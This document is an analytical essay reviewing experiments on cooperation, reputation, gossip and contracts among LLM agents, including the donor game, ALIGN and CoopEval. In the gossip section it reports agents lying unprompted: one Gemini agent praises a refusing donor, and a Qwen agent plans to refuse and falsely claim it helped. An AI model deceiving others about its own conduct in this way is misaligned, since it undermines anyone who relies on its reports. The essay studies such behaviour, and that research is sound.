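The system prompt tells agents to maximise their units and says that only the best-performing half will survive. These aims can conflict. If all twelve agents cooperate fully and average 30,720 units, the program still replaces six of them, as it would if nobody gave anything. Cooperation can increase everyone's units, but the average chance of survival stays at one half.

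A calculation shows how much the aim of earning units can differ from the aim of outranking other agents. If all twelve agents give half of their balance every time, whatever the record shows, each averages 394 units over the two games. If one of them stops giving altogether, and the program draws partners at random from the other set, the refuser averages about 488 units, a gain of 24 per cent, while the other eleven fall to about 216 on average. This moderate gain in units comes with a much larger gain in rank, which raises the refuser's chance of survival from even to nearly certain, mostly because refusing makes everyone else poorer.

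Agents can prevent this if they punish refusal firmly enough, so survival by rank makes cooperation harder to sustain but does not rule it out. For example, under Claude's tenth-generation rule, in a population where everyone holds 100 units and normally gives 89, an agent that refuses once ends up 39 units worse off, as calculated earlier. Its recipient loses 178 units, but the donor who then withholds help saves 64. The other eleven agents lose only about 10 units each on average, so the refuser falls behind them. This calculation leaves out later rounds.

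It also makes punishment harder to interpret. An agent that spends 10 units to destroy 20 of a rival's may be enforcing a norm or trying to overtake the rival. Gemini agents punished most often, and the prompt gave them both reasons to do so.

Nathan Labenz, host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, raised a related point with Vallinder and Hughes, and Hughes agreed. Labenz argued that because agents survive by rank, one that doubts the others has a good reason not to give. Newcomers have a further advantage because they read the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. In a society where everyone gives everything, a newcomer could work out that it will win by giving nothing.

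An evolutionary experiment with a fixed population size must compare players in some way. Nowak and Sigmund's players also competed for places in the next generation, but they could not read about the competition. An experimenter could test how much of GPT-4o's low giving was a response to the warning by keeping the selection and removing the warning from the prompt. In the same interview, Vallinder also suggests having whole groups compete, a setup in which the more cooperative groups tend to do better.

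### Two ways for giving to rise

Suppose that a population gives 50 per cent on average, that its six survivors give 51, and that the six newcomers who read their advice give 57. The next generation averages 54. Of the rise of four points, one comes from selection and three come from rewriting. In general, if m is the average of the old population, s that of the survivors and n that of the newcomers, the change is

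(s − m) + (n − s)/2.

The first term is selection, and the second is the effect of rewriting. If the second term stays positive across generations, donations increase even when s equals m and the richest agents are no more generous than the rest.

The evidence for the first term is weak. In six of the ten generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents who dropped out. A fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten tosses 38 per cent of the time. Vallinder and Hughes mention mutation bias as a possible cause in their full paper, but the short version of 2025 attributes Claude's rise only to generous first-generation donations and the survival of generous agents.

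The printed example strategies are consistent with rewriting steadily shifting the donations, but also with selection. All three first-generation Claude strategies begin with a donation of 40 per cent, and the three from the tenth generation begin with 55, 60 and 62 per cent. The three GPT-4o strategies from the tenth generation begin with 6, 6 and 1 per cent.

A language model can also change a population of texts without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote short computer programs, and nothing rewarded good programs or removed bad ones. The chains of rewrites converged on recurring forms and their diversity stagnated, across several models, prompts and starting programs. Programs are not donation strategies, but the result means that similar final strategies across several runs do not by themselves show that selection favoured them.

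### An experiment that separated selection from rewriting

Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment included the control that the donor game lacked. The agents differed only in their system prompts, and all received the same problem each round, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. A new agent would lose a net 400 units on each mistake and go bankrupt on its third in a row. In the other market, mistakes had no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, would lose a net 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round. Each new agent's parent was one of the five most profitable survivors.

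The neutral condition had no money, and the program removed two random agents in every round. All three conditions used the same rewriting instruction, which called for variation and did not mention accuracy or cost. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not adapt by reasoning about the market. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

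| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Replacements per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 18.6 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 48.5 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 48.0 |

The replacement figures follow from the number of agents that Pilgrim and colleagues report for each condition.

Accuracy collapsed when tokens cost money, although mistakes carried no penalty. Agents that wrote out more steps were usually more accurate (correlation 0.82), so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. By the end, prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, the entire final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

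Pilgrim and colleagues counted each run as one observation because agents within a run inherit their prompts from one another and so are not independent. They also corrected for running twelve tests. After the correction, the final accuracy gap (94 versus 67 per cent) was significant (p = 0.041), but the gap in token use between the same two conditions was not (p = 0.212). They therefore attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection, but not the rise in token use where mistakes cost money.

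The rise from 312 to 443 tokens was significant when compared only with its own starting point (p = 0.016), so without the neutral condition it would have looked like clear evidence of evolution. Vallinder and Hughes make the same kind of comparison when they follow Claude's giving from the first generation to the tenth.

The neutral condition is an imperfect baseline for the market that punished mistakes. Agents' prompts were replaced more than twice as many times in the neutral condition, so any mutation bias had more chances to act. Subtracting the neutral rise of 29 points from the market's rise of 57 would therefore probably understate the effect of selection. This problem cannot arise in the donor game, because the program always replaces six agents per generation.

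### A neutral condition for the donor game

The simplest version would keep the twelve agents, the two games and all the prompts, and change only one line of the program so that it picks the six survivors at random. If Claude's giving still rose, selection by score could not be the cause.

Choosing the six survivors at random might not remove selection for success, because new agents read the survivors' final scores next to their strategies, under a heading that presents them as the best-performing half. A newcomer could still look for the richest survivor and copy its strategy. A second control could shuffle the scores among the six strategies, so that they carry no information about which strategy worked. If giving rose with true scores but not with shuffled ones, newcomers would be learning from success. If it rose equally in both conditions, the rise would come from newcomers rewriting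 strategies without regard to success. The heading should stay the same in all conditions, because changing it would alter the prompt as well as the selection.

Thirty runs, ten for each condition, would have cost about $306 at the price that Vallinder and Hughes paid for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The experimenter would also have to separate an agent's strategy from its reactions to its partners. A survivor keeps its strategy but may give more in the next generation because its new partners are generous. The program could test every strategy, old and new, on the same invented records, such as those of recipients who had given 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, and note what the agent gives to each recipient. This is close to the fixed background population that Vallinder and Hughes propose.

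A rise in donations under random survival would still have two possible explanations. One is that the model reasoned that generosity would be beneficial, which it could do because the donor-game prompt describes the rules and the goal. In the interview on Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder notes that cultural mutation, unlike genetic mutation, can be guided in this way, since people who try to improve a technique usually have some idea of what they are doing. The other explanation is mutation bias in the strict sense, which would push donations up whether or not they were beneficial. Giving benefits the group at every multiplier that Vallinder and Hughes tried, but at a multiplier of 1 a gift only moves units from one agent to another. If Claude's newcomers still wrote more generous strategies at that multiplier than the ones they had read, the prospect of a larger total could not explain it.

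## Donor games in which agents report on one another

In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, the program gave each donor an accurate record of what the recipient had done. But strangers often know how someone has behaved only from what other people say. Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models can sustain indirect reciprocity when reputations depend entirely on what the agents write about each other. They presented their set-up, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

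### How the gossip works

A donor can pay 1 unit to give the recipient 5, or refuse. The recipient then picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes a public message about the donor in fewer than 150 words. The program adds the message to a permanent log that every agent can read. If Max refuses to help Luke, for example, Luke may post a harsh criticism, and the next agent deciding whether to help Max will see it in its prompt. The prompt also contains the agent's own past rounds and its earlier reflections on how to earn more. Messages do not change any agent's balance.

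Under the theory set out earlier, cooperation can last in an endless game if the discount factor γ is at least c/b (0.2 here) and everyone either sees every move (perfect public monitoring) or reads truthful gossip about it. The theory predicts that everyone will refuse to donate if only the donor and recipient see each move (private monitoring), or if the players know which round is the last.

The prediction for gossip relies on a weak incentive, because in Zhu and colleagues' proof a recipient's earnings do not depend on what she writes. She therefore has no reason to lie or to be honest. Justified punishment is also harder than with a public record. If Ann refuses to give to Max because he has refused others, the only witness is Max, who can report her as a free rider. Ann keeps her good reputation only if readers take into account who made the report.

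### Cooperation with and without gossip

Each population had nine agents running on the same model, and Zhu and colleagues ran every condition five times. They used eight models from 2024 and 2025 and tested private monitoring and gossip, but not perfect public monitoring. The table gives the share of decisions in which donors helped. The discount factor is 0.99 unless the column heading gives another value.

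| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip | Endless, gossip, γ = 0.5 | Endless, gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 90% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 62% | 50% |
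| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 1% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 65% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 4% |

In the endless game, gossip raised cooperation for every model. Six of the eight models never helped without gossip, and cooperation rates with gossip ranged from 60 to 100 per cent.

When agents knew which round was last, gossip made little difference to most models. Seven models never helped without gossip, and five never helped with it. With gossip, o4-mini almost never helped, while GPT-4o Mini helped nearly every time. Zhu and colleagues report a cooperation rate of 23 per cent for GPT-4o Mini without gossip, but that figure seems to come from another game. In the donor game, average earnings per round are twice the cooperation rate, so a rate of 23 per cent should give earnings of about 0.46 units. The published earnings are 0.90, and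 the whole row is identical to GPT-4o Mini's results in a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs.

The discount factor gives a sharper test, because theory predicts refusal at 0.1 but allows cooperation at 0.5 and 0.99. DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini followed this pattern closely. GPT-4o Mini helped every time at 0.1, where helping lowers the donor's payoff. Llama helped less at 0.5 than at 0.1, which is hard to explain as a response to incentives. The discount factor appeared only in the prompt and did not affect the number of rounds played, so the test measures whether a model takes a stated number into account.

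Gossip also helped in a simulated market, where six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek's thinking on, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent. Sellers running on o4-mini offered high quality 82 per cent of the time without reviews and 83 per cent with them.

### An endless game that lasted eight rounds

An agent that helps and receives help forever at γ = 0.99 should earn about 200 units in present value. The highest return that Zhu and colleagues report is 15.44, which is what an agent earns from eight rounds of full cooperation. Their appendix confirms that each agent played eight rounds. They stopped the game after 36 meetings, one for each pair of the nine agents, and each agent was the donor in four meetings and the recipient in four.

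The agents did not know that the game would stop, so the short run does not undermine their reasons for helping. But the run covers only the start of an endless game. With only four donations per agent, a slow decline in cooperation like the one in human public goods games could easily be missed.

The five runs also contain less information than five runs usually would. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The runs differ mainly in who meets whom. The log records early decisions, which then influence later ones. For Qwen and Gemini, the standard errors of the cooperation rate are 24 and 22 percentage points, about as large as five runs can produce. Most of their runs must therefore have ended close to full cooperation or close to none, and few if any of Qwen's runs were near its average of 69 per cent. This fits the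 theory, in which both outcomes are stable.

### A game theory lesson in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues obtained their main results for the endless game using prompts that include a short lesson on equilibrium, with instructions to check whether a single departure from one's strategy would increase one's payoff. They then removed the lesson and concluded that it was not critical. That holds for GPT-4o Mini, o4-mini and both versions of DeepSeek, which all helped at least 98 per cent of the time without it. But Llama's rate of helping fell from 94 to 58 per cent and Kimi's from 73 to 46, while Gemini's rose from 60 to 91.

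They report no such test for the game with a known end, where the lesson includes an instruction to work backwards from the last round. If those runs included the lesson, as seems likely, the models may have refused partly because they were following the prompt, and their refusals would not show that they would have found the argument by themselves.

Zhu and colleagues saw even larger effects when they removed the agents' stored reflections. Kimi and Qwen stopped helping altogether, while Gemini's rate of helping rose to 98 per cent. The results for o4-mini and DeepSeek with thinking on barely changed in either test, so they are the most trustworthy.

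### Two misclassified models

Zhu and colleagues count Kimi and Qwen as reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. But Kimi's developers describe K2-Instruct as a "reflex-grade model without long thinking", and according to Qwen's model card, the Instruct version "supports only non-thinking mode". The programmer Simon Willison explains that an earlier Qwen3-235B could work with or without thinking, but that version did not have "Instruct" in its name.

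Moving Kimi and Qwen out of the reasoning group leaves only o4-mini and DeepSeek with thinking on. These two fit Zhu and colleagues' conclusion better than the original four did, since both cooperate when it is in their interest and refuse when it is not. But two models are a small sample, and four of the six others also never helped without gossip. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek with thinking on and off, which differed most clearly at γ = 0.1, where thinking reduced helping from 27 per cent to zero.

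### Free riders and liars

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always refused to donate and never wrote messages. The others criticised it, and donors helped it less as its refusals accumulated. But its silence made the test easier, because a donor who refused to help it received no bad report, so the other agents never had to decide whether such a refusal had been justified.

In a harder test, two agents always refused to donate, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars. The ordinary agents could check messages against their own experience. For example, an agent that had helped a liar and then received a message saying it had refused had evidence that the sender was unreliable. Zhu and colleagues measured the gap in earnings, which does not show how much the lies reduced cooperation among the ordinary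 agents.

Some agents lied without being told to. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to. A Qwen agent condemned a donor that had just helped, and advised others not to help that donor.

When donors could also report on themselves, cooperation stayed high for some models and fell sharply for others. DeepSeek with thinking on always helped and always told the truth, and o4-mini came close. Llama's cooperation rate fell from 94 per cent in the original game to 15 per cent, and its donors reported honestly only 15 per cent of the time. Kimi's cooperation rate was 22 per cent. Qwen agents never helped. One of them reasoned that nobody had a reputation to lose in the first round, so it could refuse and claim to have helped. Zhu and colleagues' description of the system as robust to such lies is generous, because three of the eight models stopped cooperating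 almost entirely.

### Messages of one bit

To find out what the written messages contributed, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, nobody told the agents what the digits meant. Average cooperation across the eight models fell from 86 to 43 per cent, and o4-mini's fell from 98 to 20. One o4-mini donor refused to give because, without an agreed meaning for the digits, a good signal was not guaranteed to bring help later. The recipient then marked the refusal with a 0, as one would expect. The agents could probably have guessed the code, but they could not count on others to use it.

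In the other version, the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. Average cooperation recovered to 77 per cent, and o4-mini's recovered to 99 per cent. So most of the loss came from the lack of an agreed meaning for 1 and 0 rather than from the shorter message.

Zhu and colleagues still conclude that one bit cannot fully replace written gossip, because Llama, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen cooperated less when using the digits than when using full messages. None of these four gaps is much larger than its standard error, so chance could explain them. Written messages have one clear advantage because the agents already know what praise and criticism mean. Zhu and colleagues note that the models may have learned this from human text, along with human ideas about reputation.

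### What language models count as good

An agreed code does not settle which acts deserve a 1. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge donors in short stories. A typical story tells the model that it previously thought Wei was bad and that Alice refuses to help him. The model must then call Alice "good" or "bad".

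Pires and colleagues combined five wordings, 240 ordered pairs of names, nine contexts, two reputations for the recipient and two actions by the donor, which makes 43,200 prompts. For each model, they calculated how often it called the donor good under each of the four combinations of reputation and action. These four shares are the model's social norm. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Helped a good person | Refused a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person |
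|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% |

Nearly all models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about how to judge donors paired with bad recipients. Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation. Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, which also approves of refusing bad recipients. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which also condemns donors who help bad recipients.

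The verdicts depended on details of the story. Models were much less likely to approve of refusing a bad person when the story named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits. Changing the gender or apparent origin of the names shifted the verdicts by up to about ten points. Some models often failed to give a usable answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to judge many donors, especially those who had refused to help, so its figures describe only the cases it judged.

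### From verdicts to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then put each norm into a simulated population of 100 players. The players themselves are not language models. They follow one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only the good. Everyone who is not playing watches each donation and judges the donor by the norm, with occasional mistakes. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with another player's and copies the other's strategy with probability

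1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the other player's advantage and β, set to 1, determines how much payoffs matter. A player that earns the same as the other copies it half the time, and one that earns two units less copies it 88 per cent of the time. Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy. The result is the share of encounters in which donors help over the long run.

With b/c = 5, the ratio Zhu and colleagues used, and reputations on which everyone agrees, the four standard norms gave these results:

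| Norm | Judgement on helping a bad person | Judgement on refusing a bad person | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Shunning does worst because anyone who meets a bad player becomes bad, whatever they do. Small departures from a norm can also reduce cooperation. GPT-4o's norm resembles simple standing, but it produced little cooperation because the model sometimes approved of refusing to help good people. Llama 2 7B approved of nearly everything, so free riders kept good reputations and cooperation never developed.

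The ranking changes when players judge privately and may disagree. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced more cooperation than any other model's when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm produced only moderate cooperation, but the level fell much less with private reputations, because players who ignore the recipient's reputation cannot disagree about whether a refusal was justified.

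Gossip connects the two cases by reducing disagreement. In the model, players occasionally adopt another player's opinions, and these exchanges multiply disagreement by e^(−t), where t is the number of exchanges per player. After one exchange each, 37 per cent of the original disagreement remains, and after three, 5 per cent. ALIGN's public log should have a similar effect because all agents read the same messages, although they may still interpret them differently.

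Pires and colleagues also tried to steer four of the models with extra instructions. When they told Gemini 1.5 Pro that the goal was to maximise cooperation, its approval of refusing to help people with bad reputations fell from 70 to 44 per cent. The instruction moved it towards image scoring, which sustains less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when reputations are public.

These simulations assume that everyone consults the same model and adopts its verdict, which is a strong assumption about people. The verdicts also do not show how a model would act as a donor. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku seldom approved of refusing to give to a free rider, which fits Hughes's impression from preliminary tests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated agents who had done so no better than free riders.

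Newer models do not clearly judge differently from older ones. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player public goods game. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, much as in image scoring. They were more willing to approve of withholding when the prompt described the leading eight norms or explained that the aim was to resist free riding, but mainly when both of the other players had bad reputations.

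In Wei and colleagues' mathematical model, the most robust norms require a good player to withhold if either of the other two players is bad. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of this in only a minority of cases. The low approval rate is understandable, because withholding in a public goods game hurts the good member as well as the bad one.

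## Six models under repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A model that judges donors sensibly may still not act on its judgement when it has points to lose. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play the same four games under direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, mediators and contracts. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning (Gemini-R) and without (Gemini-B).

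### The games

The prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. This is a donor game with b = 2 and c = 1 played in both directions, plus one point for each player.

The public goods game has three players, who each contribute one point or nothing, and α is 1.5.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that number. If not, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. A player who names 4 against a 5 therefore gets 6 instead of 5, and the same incentive to undercut leads both players down to 2.

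In the trust game, an investor who has already handed over 1 point decides whether to hand over 4 more. The other player's business multiplies the investment by four, and that player either splits the proceeds or keeps them. Investing and splitting gives each player 10 points. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

The prompts do not name the games, and they label the actions A0, A1 and so on. They tell each model to maximise its own total points. The model gives a probability for each action, and the program uses these probabilities to draw one action at random.

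### The four mechanisms

Under repetition, the same players keep meeting, and each prompt lists what they did in the last three rounds.

Under reputation, the program draws new partners at random every round. In the simple version, a player sees its partner's last three rounds. In the fuller version, it also sees what the partner's earlier partners had done before those meetings, and what those players' own partners had done, within the same three rounds. This should help the player recognise when a partner's refusal to cooperate was justified.

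Under mediation, each player proposes a rule for a mediator that acts for anyone who delegates to it. The players vote, and the program picks one of the proposals with the most approvals. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If Ann delegates, Ben gets 2 points by delegating too and 1 by defecting on his own. If Ann does not delegate, Ben scores the same whether he delegates or defects.

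Under contracts, the players propose and vote on payments tied to actions, and the winning contract takes effect only if everyone signs it. For example, a contract might give each cooperator 2 points from the other player. Two cooperators still get 2 each, because the payments cancel out. A lone cooperator gets 2 instead of 0, and the defector gets 1 instead of 3. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

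Under repetition and reputation, the models are told that each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting once gains 1 point. If partners respond by defecting for the three rounds in which they can see that defection, the defector loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism, although universal defection is still an equilibrium too. For the fuller reputation system, their proof of subgame perfection uses the standing rule and requires an unlimited history. With a limited history, they prove only a weaker result, in which the threat of punishment need not be credible.

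Tewolde and colleagues ran every match-up three times. Each model made 8,586 decisions, which is more than 50,000 in total.

### How much each mechanism helped

On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the figures for single games are calculated from the payoffs they report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
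|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) later tested nine models, most of them newer, in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and again only GPT-4o cooperated. These results come from prompts that left the game unnamed and instructed the models to maximise points. Other wordings can produce more cooperation.

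Contracts and mediation did best, but they also require the least of a model. A good contract makes cooperation the best action in a single round, so a model that always picks the action with the highest payoff will cooperate under the contract and defect without it. The program also enforces every payment, which real agents could not take for granted. Writing the contract is harder. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. One good proposal is usually enough, though, since the players vote. Mediation lost points mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best action but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

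Kundu and colleagues add another mechanism, in which the prompt tells two players how similarly they answered a set of test questions. They rank the better versions second, with a score of about 0.72, just above mediation at 0.70. But the similarity score comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone, while the mediation score is an average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mediation scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, so similarity would rank fourth. Some models also cooperated when the prompt said that the similarity score came from coin tosses.

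### Three ways to score a model

The simplest score is a model's mean payoff over all match-ups. It depends on which other models take part, because a model can score well by exploiting weak partners.

Tewolde and colleagues therefore also apply replicator dynamics. They start with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, they multiply each model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and rescale the shares to sum to one. If one model keeps earning one point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows about 150-fold in 50 steps. Each model's score is its payoff against the final population.

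The two scores can rank the same model very differently. In one example from the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common. Qwen, GPT-4o and Gemini-R then lost population share to the other three models, and Qwen's payoff ended up second-lowest.

A simpler population shows how this can happen. Suppose that equal numbers of players in a long prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat. The unconditional cooperators average 1.33 points per round, and the other two types average 1.67. The defectors tie with the tit-for-tat players only because they earn 3 points per round against each unconditional cooperator. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out, defectors in an even mix with tit-for-tat players average 1 point per round, while the tit-for-tat players average 1.5.

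Players can also use contracts to profit from a partner's mistakes. Claude's mean payoff in the public goods game with contracts was 0.85, with a standard error of 0.62 over three repeats. A standard error that large is possible only if Claude averaged less than 0.5 in at least one repeat. The game itself never pays less than 0.5, so Claude must have lost points through contracts it had signed.

*Deviation Ratings*, by Marris, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), introduced the remaining score, the deviation rating. The method assumes that users choose which model will play for them, and it finds a stable pattern of choices, from which no user gains by switching to one fixed model. Each model's rating is the average change in payoff for a user who switches to it, so the best possible rating is zero. If several patterns are stable, the method picks the one in which switching would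 lower payoffs the most.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only stable pattern is for everyone to defect, which gives each player a payoff of 1. A program that always defects has a rating of 0. One that always cooperates has a rating of −1, because a player who switches to it while the others defect gets 0 instead of 1. Adding a second copy of the cooperating program leaves both ratings unchanged but raises the defector's mean payoff over all opponents from 2 to 2.33. This matters in *CoopEval* because the two versions of Gemini may behave so much alike that a plain average in effect counts one model twice.

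Gemini 3 Flash did best overall on these scores and GPT-4o worst. Selection raised the average payoff to between 0.99 and 1.00 under repetition, mediation and contracts, and lowered it to 0.02 without a mechanism. These calculations only reweight payoffs from games already played, so no model changed its behaviour. They show that the models that do well under these mechanisms cooperate with one another. Mutation bias could not affect the results, as it could over Vallinder and Hughes's ten generations, because no model rewrote its strategy.

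Tewolde and colleagues could not apply selection or deviation ratings to reputation, where a model has no fixed set of opponents. A model's mean payoff under reputation is also a poor guide to how cooperative it is. With the simple records, Gemini-B earned the least of the six and Qwen the most. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis free rode or undercut their partners 50 to 100 per cent of the time. So the Geminis may have earned little because they cooperated early and other models exploited them.

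### Direct and indirect reciprocity in the same models

Repetition, where models meet the same partner again, led to better cooperation than either form of reputation in every game. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. Repetition scored between 0.77 and 0.86 across all five settings, and reputation scored between 0.32 and 0.54.

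Part of the gap may come from mixing different models rather than from weak indirect reciprocity. A defector disrupts cooperation only in its own match-ups under repetition, but under reputation it meets many players, and those who punish it acquire bad records themselves. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors could be enough to "poison the well". A population of only Claude agents, like those in the donor game, might do much better.

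The reputation system also doesn't fully exclude direct reciprocity, because random pairing lets players meet again. In the paper's sample prompt, the next partner is the agent the player met in the previous round. Repeat meetings should make cooperation easier, so the score for indirect reciprocity alone might be even lower.

#### More information did not help

The fuller records lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. Nearly two thirds of this drop comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, which is closest to the donor game, the difference of 0.05 is about the size of its standard error. Across all five settings of that game, scores average 0.44 with both the simple and the fuller records. So the extra information did not help, and whether it lowered scores depends on the game.

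The longer record did seem to help Claude in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, but that record was only three short lines, and all the agents ran on the same model.

#### A shorter future seemed to raise cooperation

With the simple records, the score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.54 when the prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round to 0.41 at 80 per cent and 0.32 at 90 per cent, the opposite of what theory predicts. With the fuller records, the pattern was less regular, with scores of 0.47, 0.36 and 0.41.

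The way Tewolde and colleagues calculate the score could explain this result. To avoid the noise of random endings, they run a fixed number of rounds (15 in the main experiment) and weight each round by the stated chance of reaching it. The first round makes up about 30 per cent of the score when the chance of continuing is 70 per cent, and a little over 10 per cent when it is 90 per cent. If cooperation declines during the game, the score will therefore be higher at 70 per cent than at 90 per cent, even if the players ignore the stated chance. For example, a population that starts with 80 per cent cooperation and loses a fifth of it every round would score 0.55, 0.46 and 0.36 at 70, 80 and 90 per cent, which is close to the actual results. Average cooperation in each round would show whether the models responded to the stated chance at all.

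#### Less help for cooperators than for strangers

The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They cooperated more often with partners who had just cooperated, and most often with partners who had no history yet. Under image scoring, a player who has just helped should receive at least as much help as a newcomer.

The comparison is not quite fair to the models because partners without a history appear only in the first round. By round 8, a player may have met several defectors and expect little cooperation from anyone. Its partner's record may show cooperation in round 7 but defection in rounds 5 and 6. A cleaner test would show a model two partners in the same round, one with a record of only cooperation and one with no history.

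The models' written reasoning also suggests that they had difficulty with reputation. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the explanations into 15 categories. Under reputation, 58 per cent mentioned uncertainty about the other players, the highest share under any mechanism. The explanations occasionally mentioned reciprocity under repetition, but never under reputation.

### Whether the prompt format explains the result

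The fuller records are awkward to read because each player's history branches into the histories of its partners, and the same match can appear in several places. The sample prompt uses 14 lines to describe six matches, one of which appears four times. The extra information should show whether a defection was justified, but in this prompt it does not. The next partner, Agent #10, defected once, against Agent #9 in round 8, and the record does not go back far enough for the model to tell whether Agent #9 deserved it.

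Tewolde suggests in a later essay, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, that agents may find contracts and mediators easier to understand than histories, and that the fuller records may just add clutter. Scores at different history lengths offer a rough check. In the prisoner's dilemma, the score was 0.54 with a record of two rounds (6 lines in the branching format), 0.36 with three rounds (14 lines) and 0.41 with four (30 lines). The drop from two rounds to three fits the clutter explanation, but more than doubling the lines again did not lower the score further.

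The stag hunt results are a stronger reason to doubt that clutter is the main problem. In this game, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, so nobody is tempted to free ride. Tewolde and colleagues used it as a baseline. With the same branching records, the models earned 4.89 points on average, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism and 5 under full cooperation. The branching format did not stop them from cooperating when they had no reason to exploit each other. It also cannot explain the weak results of the simple records, which have no branches.

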